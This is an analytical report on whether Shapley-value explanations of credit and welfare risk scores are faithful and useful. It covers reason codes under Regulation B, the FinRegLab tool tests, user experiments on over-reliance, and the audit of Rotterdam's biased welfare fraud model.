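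The top two rows show the two comparisons that Regulation B names, with past borrowers standing in for all applicants. One puts credit use first and leaves out the missed payment, while the other puts the missed payment first. Regulation B also allows other methods that give "substantially similar" results, but this is hard to apply to A because the two named methods don't give similar results.

Suppose the lender uses the 1,300 borrowers the model would accept, which seems the most sensible of the four options. It then has to merge related features. The three-tree model has only one feature for missed payments, but a larger model might have separate ones for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If these shared the 1.26 equally, each would get 0.42, and credit use would rank first with 0.92. Adding the three together puts missed payments back in first place. Blattner and colleagues say that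 lenders often group features this way even with logistic regression.

Merging can also go too far. If the lender combined missed payments and credit use under "credit history", the group would get 2.18 and easily rank first, but A would learn very little from the letter. The 2023 circular warned against such broad categories.

The lender then matches each feature or group to a reason code. If its list has no phrase for credit use, an official may pick something close, such as "too much debt for your income". That would be false, since the three-tree model doesn't use income. The lender must also add any reason that comes from outside the model. For example, if the lender automatically refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, that rule won't appear in the Shapley values.

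Finally, the lender cuts the list to a few reasons. A real model may have hundreds of features for four places, while the three-tree model has too few to fill them. Software that fills every place would list "length of residence" as A's third reason, although a longer stay would not have changed the decision. A better letter would give only "recent missed payment" and "high use of available credit".

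### Did the named features matter to the model?

Blattner and colleagues tested the first part of this process on real credit records. Their data covered just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011–12, with 652 features for each person. They built four models to predict serious payment problems over the following two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each used 44 features. Two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652.

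The researchers then selected 3,000 people with a default probability above 10% under the XGBoost model and treated them as refused. Five technology companies used their own explanation tools to name four features behind each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Most of the tools used SHAP, and the rest used LIME.

The first test was whether the model would also refuse another applicant who was as similar as possible on the four named features. If the model would accept that person, the four features had left out something important.

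The same idea works for applicant A. The three-tree model would refuse every past borrower with both a missed payment and credit use above 70%. But it would accept 300 of the 500 with a missed payment (60%) and 100 of the 300 with high credit use (33%). So a letter giving only one of the two reasons would do badly on this test, even though each one-item list in the table above comes from correctly calculated Shapley values.

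The second test improved the four named features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models.

| How the tool chose four features | Similar applicants accepted | Refused applicants accepted after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The tools that picked the largest positive SHAP values clearly did best. Changing the four features they picked also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the four features most closely correlated with those. LIME was little better than chance on the complex models, and changing the features it picked raised the predicted risk slightly on average. It did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME fits a linear approximation.

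Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. They did worse, with up to 24% of similar applicants accepted. Suppose the three-tree model scores someone with a missed payment, 80% credit use and five years at the same address. Compared with applicant C, their Shapley values are 2.0 for the missed payment, 0 for credit use and −0.4 for time at address. Ranking by size would make time at address the second reason for refusal, although it counted in their favour. The applicant would have no way to spot the mistake, since the notice need only say "length of residence".

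Even the good tools often picked different features. For the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values shared on average only 1.8 of their four features. Blattner and colleagues say that most such disagreements disappear when related features are grouped, but their figures seem less reassuring. With 14 groups based on the kind of information, such as credit use or severe delinquency, the overlap rose only to 2.25. It reached 3.1 when they grouped features by loan product, but there were only four such groups, so a good deal of overlap was inevitable.

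Changing the model altered the named features more than changing the tool did. When the same kind of SHAP tool was applied to the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the named features matched. The two models were about equally accurate, so this is another example of the Rashomon effect, this time in real credit records.

The researchers also asked companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each person accepted within a year. For the XGBoost model, the suggestions worked for 36% of people on average. The most successful tool worked for 98%, but with an average of 235 changes per person, while the least successful suggested four and worked for 7%. In a model with 652 features, a feature can be a true reason for a refusal and still have too small an effect to reverse it.

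These results are a few years old and cover only part of the process of producing a refusal letter. The data provider had masked some feature names, so the researchers could not test how well the features translated into reason codes. No loan officers or applicants took part, and the researchers had no known correct list to compare the tools' results with. FinRegLab's policy follow-up, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (December 2023), repeats that lenders need to identify reliably what drives the prediction for a specific applicant. The tests show that some tools can do this fairly well, at least when judged against the model's own behaviour.

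### Making risk rise with missed payments

Many lenders would find it unacceptable if another missed payment improved somebody's score. A monotonic constraint prevents this. The modeller chooses the direction in which a feature may move the score, and the software rejects any split that would break the rule.

Constraining a model seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly. One company in the FinRegLab study supplied an XGBoost model with 192 features, 187 of them constrained. Blattner and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. They hid which company built which model, but all six company models scored between 0.844 and 0.871, compared with 0.871 for the researchers' own unconstrained XGBoost model and 0.820 for logistic regression. The constrained model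 therefore scored at most 0.027 below the unconstrained one and at least 0.024 above logistic regression. Any loss may be partly due to the company's use of fewer features. This is only one model, and the result could differ for other data.

The constraint has a more definite effect on the reasons. In the odd model described earlier, credit use adds 0 up to 70%, 2 between 70% and 78%, and 1 above that. If the lender refuses anyone whose score is above 1.6, somebody at 75% is refused and somebody at 80% is accepted. When we compare the refused person with the accepted one, credit use gets a Shapley value of +1. The refusal letter would give "high use of available credit" as the reason, although the accepted person used a larger share.

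A monotonic constraint prevents the score from falling as credit use rises. If the two upper bands had equal numbers of past borrowers, the closest fit by squared error would give both bands 1.5. The two people would then get the same decision, and credit use would explain no difference between them.

In general, if the risk score can only rise as a feature gets worse, switching from the reference person's value to a worse one never lowers the score, whatever order the features are changed in. An interventional Shapley value averages these changes, so it can be positive only if the applicant is worse than the reference person on that feature. This makes reason codes safer, because they usually imply a direction even when they don't state one.

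But the constraint does not determine which reference to use. The three-tree model meets the constraint for all three features, yet applicant A's list of reasons still changed when the reference changed.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

A list of Shapley values is hard to read, so some researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to explain them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model and a logistic regression on 39,239 loans from the American online lender LendingClub, then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 of the loans.

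In one task, the language model received a ranking of the features, based on Shapley values for XGBoost, and had to return it as a list. Of 3,000 lists, 2,999 were correct. The other changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". In a real letter, that error would have given the applicant a false reason for the refusal.

This was a test of copying. The language models wrote no sentences, so they had no chance to get a direction wrong or to claim that a feature caused somebody's money problems. A full letter to applicant A, for example, might add that the missed payment "shows difficulty managing debt", which doesn't follow from a Shapley value of 1.26. The result can't show whether such a letter would be faithful. If the lender only needs the right phrases in the right order, a fixed template can supply them without any risk of invention.

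In the other task, the language models received the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan, but no ranking, and had to name the four most important of 24 features. For XGBoost, 10% to 23% of their choices matched the top four by Shapley value, depending on the language model. Random guessing would match 17%. Two worked examples raised the range to 20% to 38%, which is still at best about one and a half of the four features.

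Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. Newer language models may guess better, but the prompt contained neither the trees nor the attributions, so the language models could not look up the real reasons.

A lender could also use a language model to make the credit prediction itself and generate reasons for it. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested this with three small open models and found that the generated reasons often disagreed with Shapley values calculated from the models' own predictions. In either use, a plausible explanation is poor evidence of what produced the score.

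### An accurate list for a wrong refusal

Even if the lender does everything well and A's refusal letter lists the missed payment and high credit use as the reasons, a loan officer who reviews the case can't tell from this list whether the refusal was right.

A second applicant could have a file identical to A's in which the missed payment is a clerical error, so the lender should have approved the loan. This applicant would get the same Shapley values and the same letter as A. No improvement in the attribution method could distinguish the two cases, because the method uses the same data for both.

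The list also stays the same whatever happened to similar borrowers. If 5 of the 40 past borrowers with A's three answers had defaulted, instead of 14, their default rate would be 12.5%, well below the lender's 27% threshold. Refusing people like A would then be a mistake even by the lender's own standard, but the reasons in the letter would still accurately describe the model.

The FinRegLab tests have the same limit. They checked whether the model would also refuse similar people, and a model that is wrong about a whole group can pass that test perfectly. Checking whether the refusals were correct would require knowing who would have repaid. The researchers had no repayment outcome for 142,033 of the 312,715 people in the training data, mainly because lenders had turned them down.

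The best argument for the list is that it helps people find errors. One purpose of the American rules is to help people correct mistakes in their credit reports, and somebody who reads "recent missed payment" but has never missed one will know that something is wrong. The list provides this benefit even if neither the applicant nor the loan officer understands the trees.

But it works only if the faulty input is on the list. If the lender had compared A with the accepted applicants closest to the threshold, the letter would have mentioned only credit use, and a wrongly recorded missed payment could have gone unnoticed. With applicant C as the comparison, the letter would have mentioned only the missed payment, and the lender's record of A's credit limit could have been out of date without anyone noticing. A loan officer should therefore see the reasons under more than one comparison, along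 with the recorded value behind each, such as the date of the missed payment and the credit limit on file. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to put these details in the letter, but A is the person most likely to know if they are wrong.

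## Do explanations help people judge scores and catch errors?

A list of reasons for applicant A's refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was right, but it might help a loan officer find out. Researchers can test this by giving people scores, some of them wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how often people decide correctly. Over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong score, is the most important thing to measure because officials review scores mainly to catch errors.

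### Fraud reviews with Shapley charts

In the experiment closest to an official's work, 37 people used eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews. It was part of the 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who also tested the versions by computer. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, but the group was unusually expert in the method. Twenty-five already knew Shapley values, and 18 rated their own knowledge of machine learning as high.

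The cases came from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud-detection system, two sets of credit records, an income survey and medical records from pregnancies. A logistic regression and a boosted-tree model scored the cases in each dataset. Participants saw the score, how it ranked among other scores, and the person's data. Usually they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

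None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and chance could account for all of these differences. But three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half (1.49, 1.55 and 1.58 times). If people would feel strongly confident in 50% of cases without an explanation, an increase of that size would make it 60%.

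Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The company would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help, so the affiliation is little reason to doubt a disappointing result.

The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is a little too strong. All eight estimates were above 1, but four of them, including the 1.11 for the interventional version, could easily be due to chance. The researchers also warn of automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. They infer this from the gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than from a count of the wrong scores people accepted.

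The result for accuracy is also less certain than it seems. For the version with the best estimate, 1.19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If people decided correctly 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to between 65% and 80% with one. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. It provides even less evidence about professionals. If the five analysts did an equal share of the reviews, they did about 500, or about 56 for each of the eight versions and for the comparison without an explanation.

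The size of the model's error affected people's accuracy much more than any explanation did. The further the score was from the truth, the more often people decided wrongly. They may have followed the score, or cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people who see the same data.

People's ratings of the explanations did not match the results of the computer tests. The all-zero reference, which had done best on a standard test of faithfulness to the model, was rated least clear, and the typical review took 16% longer with it. Participants gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that fills in each absent feature separately, as if the features were unrelated. They were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. A lender therefore can't rely on software tests to predict how its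 loan officers will react to a chart.

### Spotting a wrong refusal

A much larger trial tested explanations on 8,860 members of the public, all British adults recruited online. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report it in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The model was a single decision tree, built from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

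Each participant imagined being five different loan applicants and either accepted or challenged the decision in each case. They earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. One acceptance and one refusal were right. The other three decisions were wrong refusals:

- In one, the algorithm had used a debt-collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist.
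- In another, the tree relied entirely on recent debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and credit use of only 11%.
- In the third, the tree failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

The control group saw a table of all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the features that the tree used, with each feature's importance and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third group saw both kinds of information about the features used. The fourth group saw the same as the third, plus the tree's rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

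| | All data (control) | Features used | Both | Both, plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant features ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

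The first five rows give the percentage of people who judged the decision correctly, and the last three columns give the difference from the control group in percentage points. Showing people which features mattered made them slightly more accurate when the data was wrong, though nearly everyone already judged that case correctly. When the logic was at fault, it reduced accuracy by a larger amount, yet people became more confident. The control group accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups did, so it wasn't simply more suspicious of every decision.

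The explanations helped people identify the feature that was most important to the algorithm. In the control group, 67% identified it correctly, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. But knowing this did not help people notice that the algorithm had given the feature too much weight.

On another question, about the algorithm's role, only 46% of the control group correctly answered that it compares applicants with similar people and flags high-risk ones for manual review. The figure was 12 points lower among people who saw the rule. An exact rule may make a decision seem final even when a person is supposed to check it.

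Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for their results. One is that errors are easier to notice when there is less to read. The tables showing only the features used were shorter than the table of all the data, so a wrong entry stood out more. Belton and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people found it harder to detect a model's mistakes when they had more information. If this is the reason, the small benefit could disappear with a larger model. For example, one wrong entry would be very hard to spot in a table of the 315 features in Rotterdam's model.

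They also suggest that when people see the algorithm's logic, they check whether it was followed and stop asking whether it is sound. An official with the table for the three-tree model could make the same mistake. The official can confirm that applicant A's numbers add up to 0.1 and that the lender refuses everyone above −1.0. The refusal then looks correct, but this check doesn't help the official decide whether A would repay.

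The best evidence for this second idea comes from comparing the last two groups, since the rule was the only difference between them. Adding the rule cut correct judgements from 71% to 59% when the tree gave too much weight to one feature, and from 36% to 31% when it ignored relevant ones. Even for wrong data, the share fell from 95% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that both ideas are speculative, because they did not design the trial to test them.

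A simpler cause, the contents of the tables, may have contributed to the result for ignored features. The control group's table included the applicant's income and the average for past applicants, which made £280,000 stand out. The other groups' tables left out any feature the tree had not used. Participants in those groups could still see the income in the applicant's profile, but the explanation did not draw their attention to it. A Shapley chart has the same limitation. If applicant A had €50,000 in savings, the chart would have no bar for savings, because the three-tree model doesn't use that feature.

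Which answers were right is also somewhat debatable. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own predictions of who would miss a payment. Someone who thought a recent debt-collection account justified refusing a loan, whatever the applicant's income, was therefore marked wrong. Some people who saw the rule may have taken it for the lender's policy and judged the decision accordingly. This objection doesn't apply to the wrong-data case, where participants could check the error directly.

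The trial differed from officials' work in several ways. Participants judged decisions as if they were the applicants, the model was much simpler than a boosted-tree model, and the explanations were tables rather than Shapley charts. Every group also received an explanation, so the trial can show that some kinds of explanation are worse than others, but not whether those kinds are worse than no explanation.

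### Explanations on request

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI) used a real boosted-tree model, built with XGBoost. The participants were 306 people recruited online, more than three quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. For each of ten loan applications, they made their own judgment, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven of them.

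One group saw only the prediction. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and a statement of the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Other groups got the same five kinds of explanation through a chatbot that either followed a script or ran on the language model GPT-4.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
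| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Changed to the model's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations were much more likely to give up their own answer for the model's. This helped when the model was right, although only the scripted chatbot was significantly better than the prediction alone. When the model was wrong, people with explanations were far more likely to abandon a right answer. The percentages are rough because they average each person's rate, and each person saw only three wrong predictions.

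None of the groups did as well as the model, which was right 70% of the time, so they would have done better on average by accepting every prediction. A second scripted chatbot, which prompted people to compare the explanations with the reasons for their first answer, didn't help significantly either.

He and colleagues think the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the belief that they understood the model better than they did. In support of this, participants who felt they understood the model better, or trusted it more, were less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong. This is only a correlation, and personality may explain part of it, because people generally inclined to trust technology scored higher on all these measures.

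The GPT-4 group gives some further support. The three features its members named as most important to their decisions matched the model's SHAP ranking less closely than those named by the other groups with explanations. The researchers added this group after the main experiment, so the comparison is weaker than a planned one. GPT-4 is now an old model, but if fluent answers contribute to over-reliance on a score, a newer model that writes better could make the problem worse.

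This experiment can't isolate SHAP's contribution, because SHAP was one of five methods and participants chose which ones to open. The participants were also not loan officers. They received £4 plus five pence for each correct decision, so a mistake cost them only five pence.

### SHAP bars compared with other explanations

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave each group only one kind of explanation, which makes SHAP's effect easier to see. Their 288 participants, also recruited online, had little experience of loan approval. The applications came from the same public data that He and colleagues used. The model was a random forest, which combines many trees, as a boosted model does, but builds them separately.

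The researchers divided participants into six groups. One had no AI help, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: SHAP bars, similar past applications, an if-then rule, or three altered versions of the application showing changes that would reverse the prediction (counterfactuals). Everyone practised on eight loans, with feedback after each, and then judged eight more without feedback. The screen gave the model's accuracy as 83%, but the researchers arranged for the model to be right about only five of the final eight, to see whether people would rely on it too much.

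SHAP bars did not significantly improve accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with the bars, but the p-value of 0.035 was above the 0.01 threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The comparison group had no AI help, so any benefit may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the bars.

Counterfactuals came slightly closer to the threshold, with a p-value of 0.015. According to the paper's abstract, they improved accuracy, but this claim relies on a further analysis that the researchers did after the planned test. In that analysis, counterfactuals seem to have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. This is the pattern one would want from an explanation. The result is promising enough to deserve a proper test, but it comes from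 only one experiment with three wrong predictions.

The participants rated counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP bars. A lender that asked its loan officers which explanation they preferred might therefore choose the one that helps them less.

The model's stated confidence had a stronger effect than the explanations. The odds that people would follow a prediction were more than three times as high when the stated confidence was high as when it was low. Two high-confidence predictions were wrong, and among people who saw the predictions, 85% accepted one and 73% accepted the other. There were only eight loans, so some of this effect may come from the particular loans.

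### Why some experiments find a benefit

Cau and Spano cite several studies with better results, in which explanations improved accuracy or helped people rely on AI when they should. But some of these studies compared people who saw explanations with people who had no AI help at all. The improvement could then have come from the prediction rather than the explanation, since people who follow a fairly accurate model will usually beat people working alone.

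Results can also differ because the models are wrong at different rates. Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept every score, raising acceptance of right scores from 90% to 95% and of wrong scores from 50% to 70% (these figures are invented).

| In 100 cases | 10 wrong scores | 40 wrong scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions without the explanation | 86 | 74 |
| Correct decisions with it | 88.5 | 69 |
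| Wrong scores caught without it | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong scores caught with it | 3 | 12 |

In both columns, people behave the same way and catch fewer errors with the explanation, but the explanation would raise overall accuracy in one experiment and lower it in the other. If the model is good, an agency that measures only overall accuracy could conclude that explanations help while its officials miss more of the errors they are supposed to catch.

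This would explain much of the pattern in the loan experiments. In He and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people follow the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy stayed about the same. According to Cau and Spano, Chen and colleagues (2023) found something similar when people predicted others' incomes. Showing people similar past cases improved their accuracy when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong.

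It can't explain the British trial, where people accepted correct refusals equally often whichever explanation they saw. The kind of error mattered in that trial, because people could find incorrect data by comparing two entries, but to find flawed logic they had to disagree with the algorithm about what makes someone a good borrower. An explanation that lists the inputs makes it easier to compare entries, but it doesn't give people the knowledge of borrowers they need to spot flawed logic.

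Participants' expertise may matter too. Cau and Spano report that Wang and Yin (2022) tested explanations of reoffending predictions. When people knew something about the subject, feature contributions did more to help them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and adjust their trust. Officials usually know their field, so they may get more from a chart than members of the public. The professionals in the fraud study were not measurably more accurate than the other participants, but with only five of them, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

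### What an official can do that participants could not

In the fraud and loan experiments, participants had little information beyond the data the model had already used. To beat the model, they would have had to make better judgments from the same data, which is difficult. An official can often get new information. A loan officer reviewing applicant A's refusal can ask for bank statements, call the company that reported the missed payment, or find out that A was in hospital at the time.

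In these experiments, only the wrong-data case in the British trial gave people independent information to check the algorithm against, and more than 90% of them caught the error. The rate would probably be lower in real casework, because participants had the correct information on the same page and the researchers had told them to treat the applicant's profile as true. An official has to suspect an error first and then spend time looking for the right record.

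Shapley values might help at that point by showing a busy loan officer which records to check first. None of these four experiments tested this use, because none let people look anything up. Guiding those checks seems a more realistic aim for an explanation than enabling officers to tell from the chart alone that a score is wrong.

Training and design may also make people more critical of what they see. He and colleagues cite two experiments that reduced over-reliance on AI. Chiang and Yin used a short tutorial on the AI's limitations, while Buçinca and colleagues used design features that force people to think before they accept its advice. Cau and Spano add that people liked and trusted these features less than simple explanations, so officials may resist them. Asking people for their own answer first is not enough, since everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues gave one before seeing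 the prediction.

No caseworkers or loan officers took part in the four experiments, and the five fraud analysts are the nearest equivalent. State and colleagues questioned legal experts, who are closer to the people who handle complaints and appeals. These experts found explanations of a credit refusal hard to understand, but the study did not test whether they could tell correct refusals from incorrect ones.

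A trial with officials would have to be large. Suppose officials catch half of all wrong scores without an explanation and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual standards, researchers would need about 385 wrong scores in each of two groups. If one score in ten is wrong, each group would need nearly 4,000 files. It would need more if each official reviews many files, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

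Researchers can reduce the number of files a study needs by planting errors, but people who often see errors are likely to become more suspicious than in normal work. In the British trial, three decisions out of five were wrong. A fairer test would hide a small number of clerical errors among ordinary files, let officials consult the original records, and count separately how many right and wrong scores they accept. Clerical errors also have an undisputed right answer, whereas two experienced loan officers could reasonably disagree about how much one missed payment should count.

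## What have officials done with scores they could overrule?

Some agencies and lenders let officials overrule scores in real cases, and a few have records of what happened. The fullest record for a boosted-tree model comes from Rotterdam, where the model went badly wrong even though officials made every decision about people's benefits. Screeners at an American child-welfare hotline and loan officers at a Chinese lender did better in some respects, for reasons that have little to do with understanding the model.

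### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Dutch cities pay a basic income, called *bijstand*, to residents who could work but have no job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. The cities must periodically check that recipients are still entitled to it. Rotterdam has about 30,000 recipients. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that if the city picked people purely at random, each could expect a re-examination about once every six years.

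The city picked some people at random and found others through tips from residents and themed investigations, which could cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. From 2017 or 2018, depending on the source, it also used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and officials ranked them by score. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city referred the top tenth for investigation, but also that it investigated about 1,000 people a year this way. A tenth of the 30,000 recipients is 3,000, so officials presumably worked down the list until they had filled that year's quota. In 2019 the model accounted for 22% of investigations, according to city auditors' figures cited by Buszydlik and colleagues.

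Some investigations required only bank statements and proof of address. Others involved home visits, in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors in people's paperwork led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

The model's 315 features came from the city's own files, and some were caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance and of how well they coped with pressure and setbacks. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists further examples, including signs of low self-esteem and the ability to influence others. One of the two source systems held records on helping people back to work. A caseworker who noted low self-esteem there, perhaps to get someone support, could raise that person's fraud score.

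Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". When the reporters tested a migrant worker's profile, the missing comments raised his score slightly.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of the model's features and their importance, using a letter from the alderman in charge of welfare. On a scale where age is 100, days of medical exemption from applying for jobs are 13.8, the length of the current relationship is 12.4, the number of children is 10.9 and being a woman is 9.9. Few of the features describe anything a person did. Missed appointments, which ranked third, are an exception. But the model also used features recording good reasons for missing them, such as illness or caring for a relative, and van Schie and colleagues report that several of these raised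 the score.

### Who saw the score

Several teams worked on each case. Consultants interviewed recipients and entered information about them. A research team ran the model. A testing and monitoring team used the results to choose people for re-examination, which a separate team of investigators carried out.

The selection team could overrule the model by taking people off the list, for instance because the city had investigated them recently. But the team had only the scores, without reasons for them. Buszydlik and colleagues think that staff could have made such simple exceptions but would have struggled to spot or correct a bias without knowing how the model worked.

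The investigators, who met the recipients and examined their papers, probably never saw the scores. After Rotterdam stopped using the old model, it wrote a privacy assessment of a planned successor, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023). There the city wrote that the official who carries out a re-examination does not know how the person was selected. Buszydlik and colleagues found it unclear what investigators knew while the old model was in use.

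There is a good argument for hiding the score from investigators at that stage, because people in the loan experiments often went along with wrong predictions. An investigator who knows that someone ranked among the riskiest recipients might search harder or read an honest mistake as fraud. But if the score is hidden, an investigator who gets to know the person and finds nothing wrong can't report that the model made a mistake, because they don't know that the model picked this person. In Rotterdam, the officials who did have the score knew little about the person.

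Recipients were in the weakest position because the city didn't tell them when the model had led to an investigation, so they couldn't ask for an explanation of the score. Lighthouse Reports and its partners interviewed Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly. She said the investigations, which found that she had done nothing wrong, had harmed her mental and physical health.

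### What auditors and reporters found

The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. The auditors found that the city had not organised responsibility for the model properly, and they couldn't trace how it had settled ethical questions. They warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for something else, and lead to biased results. They found that the city had done too little to prevent this, had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms, and didn't check whether they worked better than older methods.

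The auditors reached these conclusions by asking who was responsible for what and which decisions the city had recorded, without needing an explanation of any individual score. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. Within days of the report, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil-rights group, asked the city council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

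Lighthouse Reports later measured the bias by running the model. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had weak Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had strong Dutch. A young migrant mother's chance of being flagged was more than five times that of a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

Some of the bias would have been hard to see in an explanation of one score. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from features that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. A Shapley chart for a mother might show a short bar for her children and several other short bars, so an official could easily conclude that being a parent hardly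 mattered.

The reporters didn't have the results of the investigations, so they couldn't test whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. A group can have higher scores because its members break the rules more often, or because the city investigated them more in the past. Young people's scores were especially hard to trust because the model relied on age more than on anything else, but its training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

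The city had written a script to test for bias by checking whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used the script.

The model's accuracy is disputed. According to the city's internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. When the city chose at random, it found some irregularity, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to this rate, the model's rate would have been about 32%, and roughly 680 of every 1,000 people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

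Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". The municipality of Rotterdam claimed that it predicted well, because from 2018 to 2021 it led to more stopped benefits and repayments than random selection did. These judgements are closer than they sound, because a model can find 50% more cases than random selection and still be wrong about two thirds of the people it flags. Statistics can't settle whether that is good enough, because the answer depends on how much harm an investigation does to someone who has done nothing wrong.

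In the same privacy assessment, the city argued less convincingly that the successor would beat random selection "by definition", since it would learn from randomly selected cases. But a model trained on such cases can pick up accidental patterns and do no better than chance on new people.

### How the model ended

Accounts differ on when the city stopped using the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city put it on hold in mid-2021 because it had checked the model itself and found bias that it couldn't remove. Gemeente.nu, a trade publication, reports that the city switched it off immediately after the audit. The city wrote in its privacy assessment that it built the last version in 2020 and completed the resulting investigations during 2021. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city has not used the model since the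 beginning of 2022. The entry lists February 2022 as the end date.

The city most likely stopped using the model to select people in 2021 and formally closed it a few months later. In their abstract, van Schie and colleagues give 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation, but their table shows the model in service from 2018 to 2021. By January 2023 the city was selecting people at random.

Rotterdam worked for some time on a successor that it could explain to individual recipients. It gave up because it couldn't rule out that features such as language skills were connected with nationality or origin.

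The register entry also lists age among the information the model did not process, although age was the most important feature. The alderman's August 2021 list marks the features the city was removing that year, and age isn't one of them. A complaints official who relied on the public entry would have misinformed a recipient about the main influence on their score.

### Five hazards, and what explanations could do about them

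Buszydlik and colleagues used the Rotterdam case to ask which of these problems better explanations could have solved. They borrowed a method from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. They mapped the people and teams around the model and asked how each control could fail, for example because nobody used it or it came too late. They identified five hazards, or unsafe states of the system, and then considered whether the best possible explanation methods would help.

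| Hazard | What it meant in Rotterdam | Could explanations reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor data | Caseworkers' opinions and proxies for origin went into the score | Not enough, because people must judge which features are acceptable |
| Misread results | Staff had scores without reasons | Partly |
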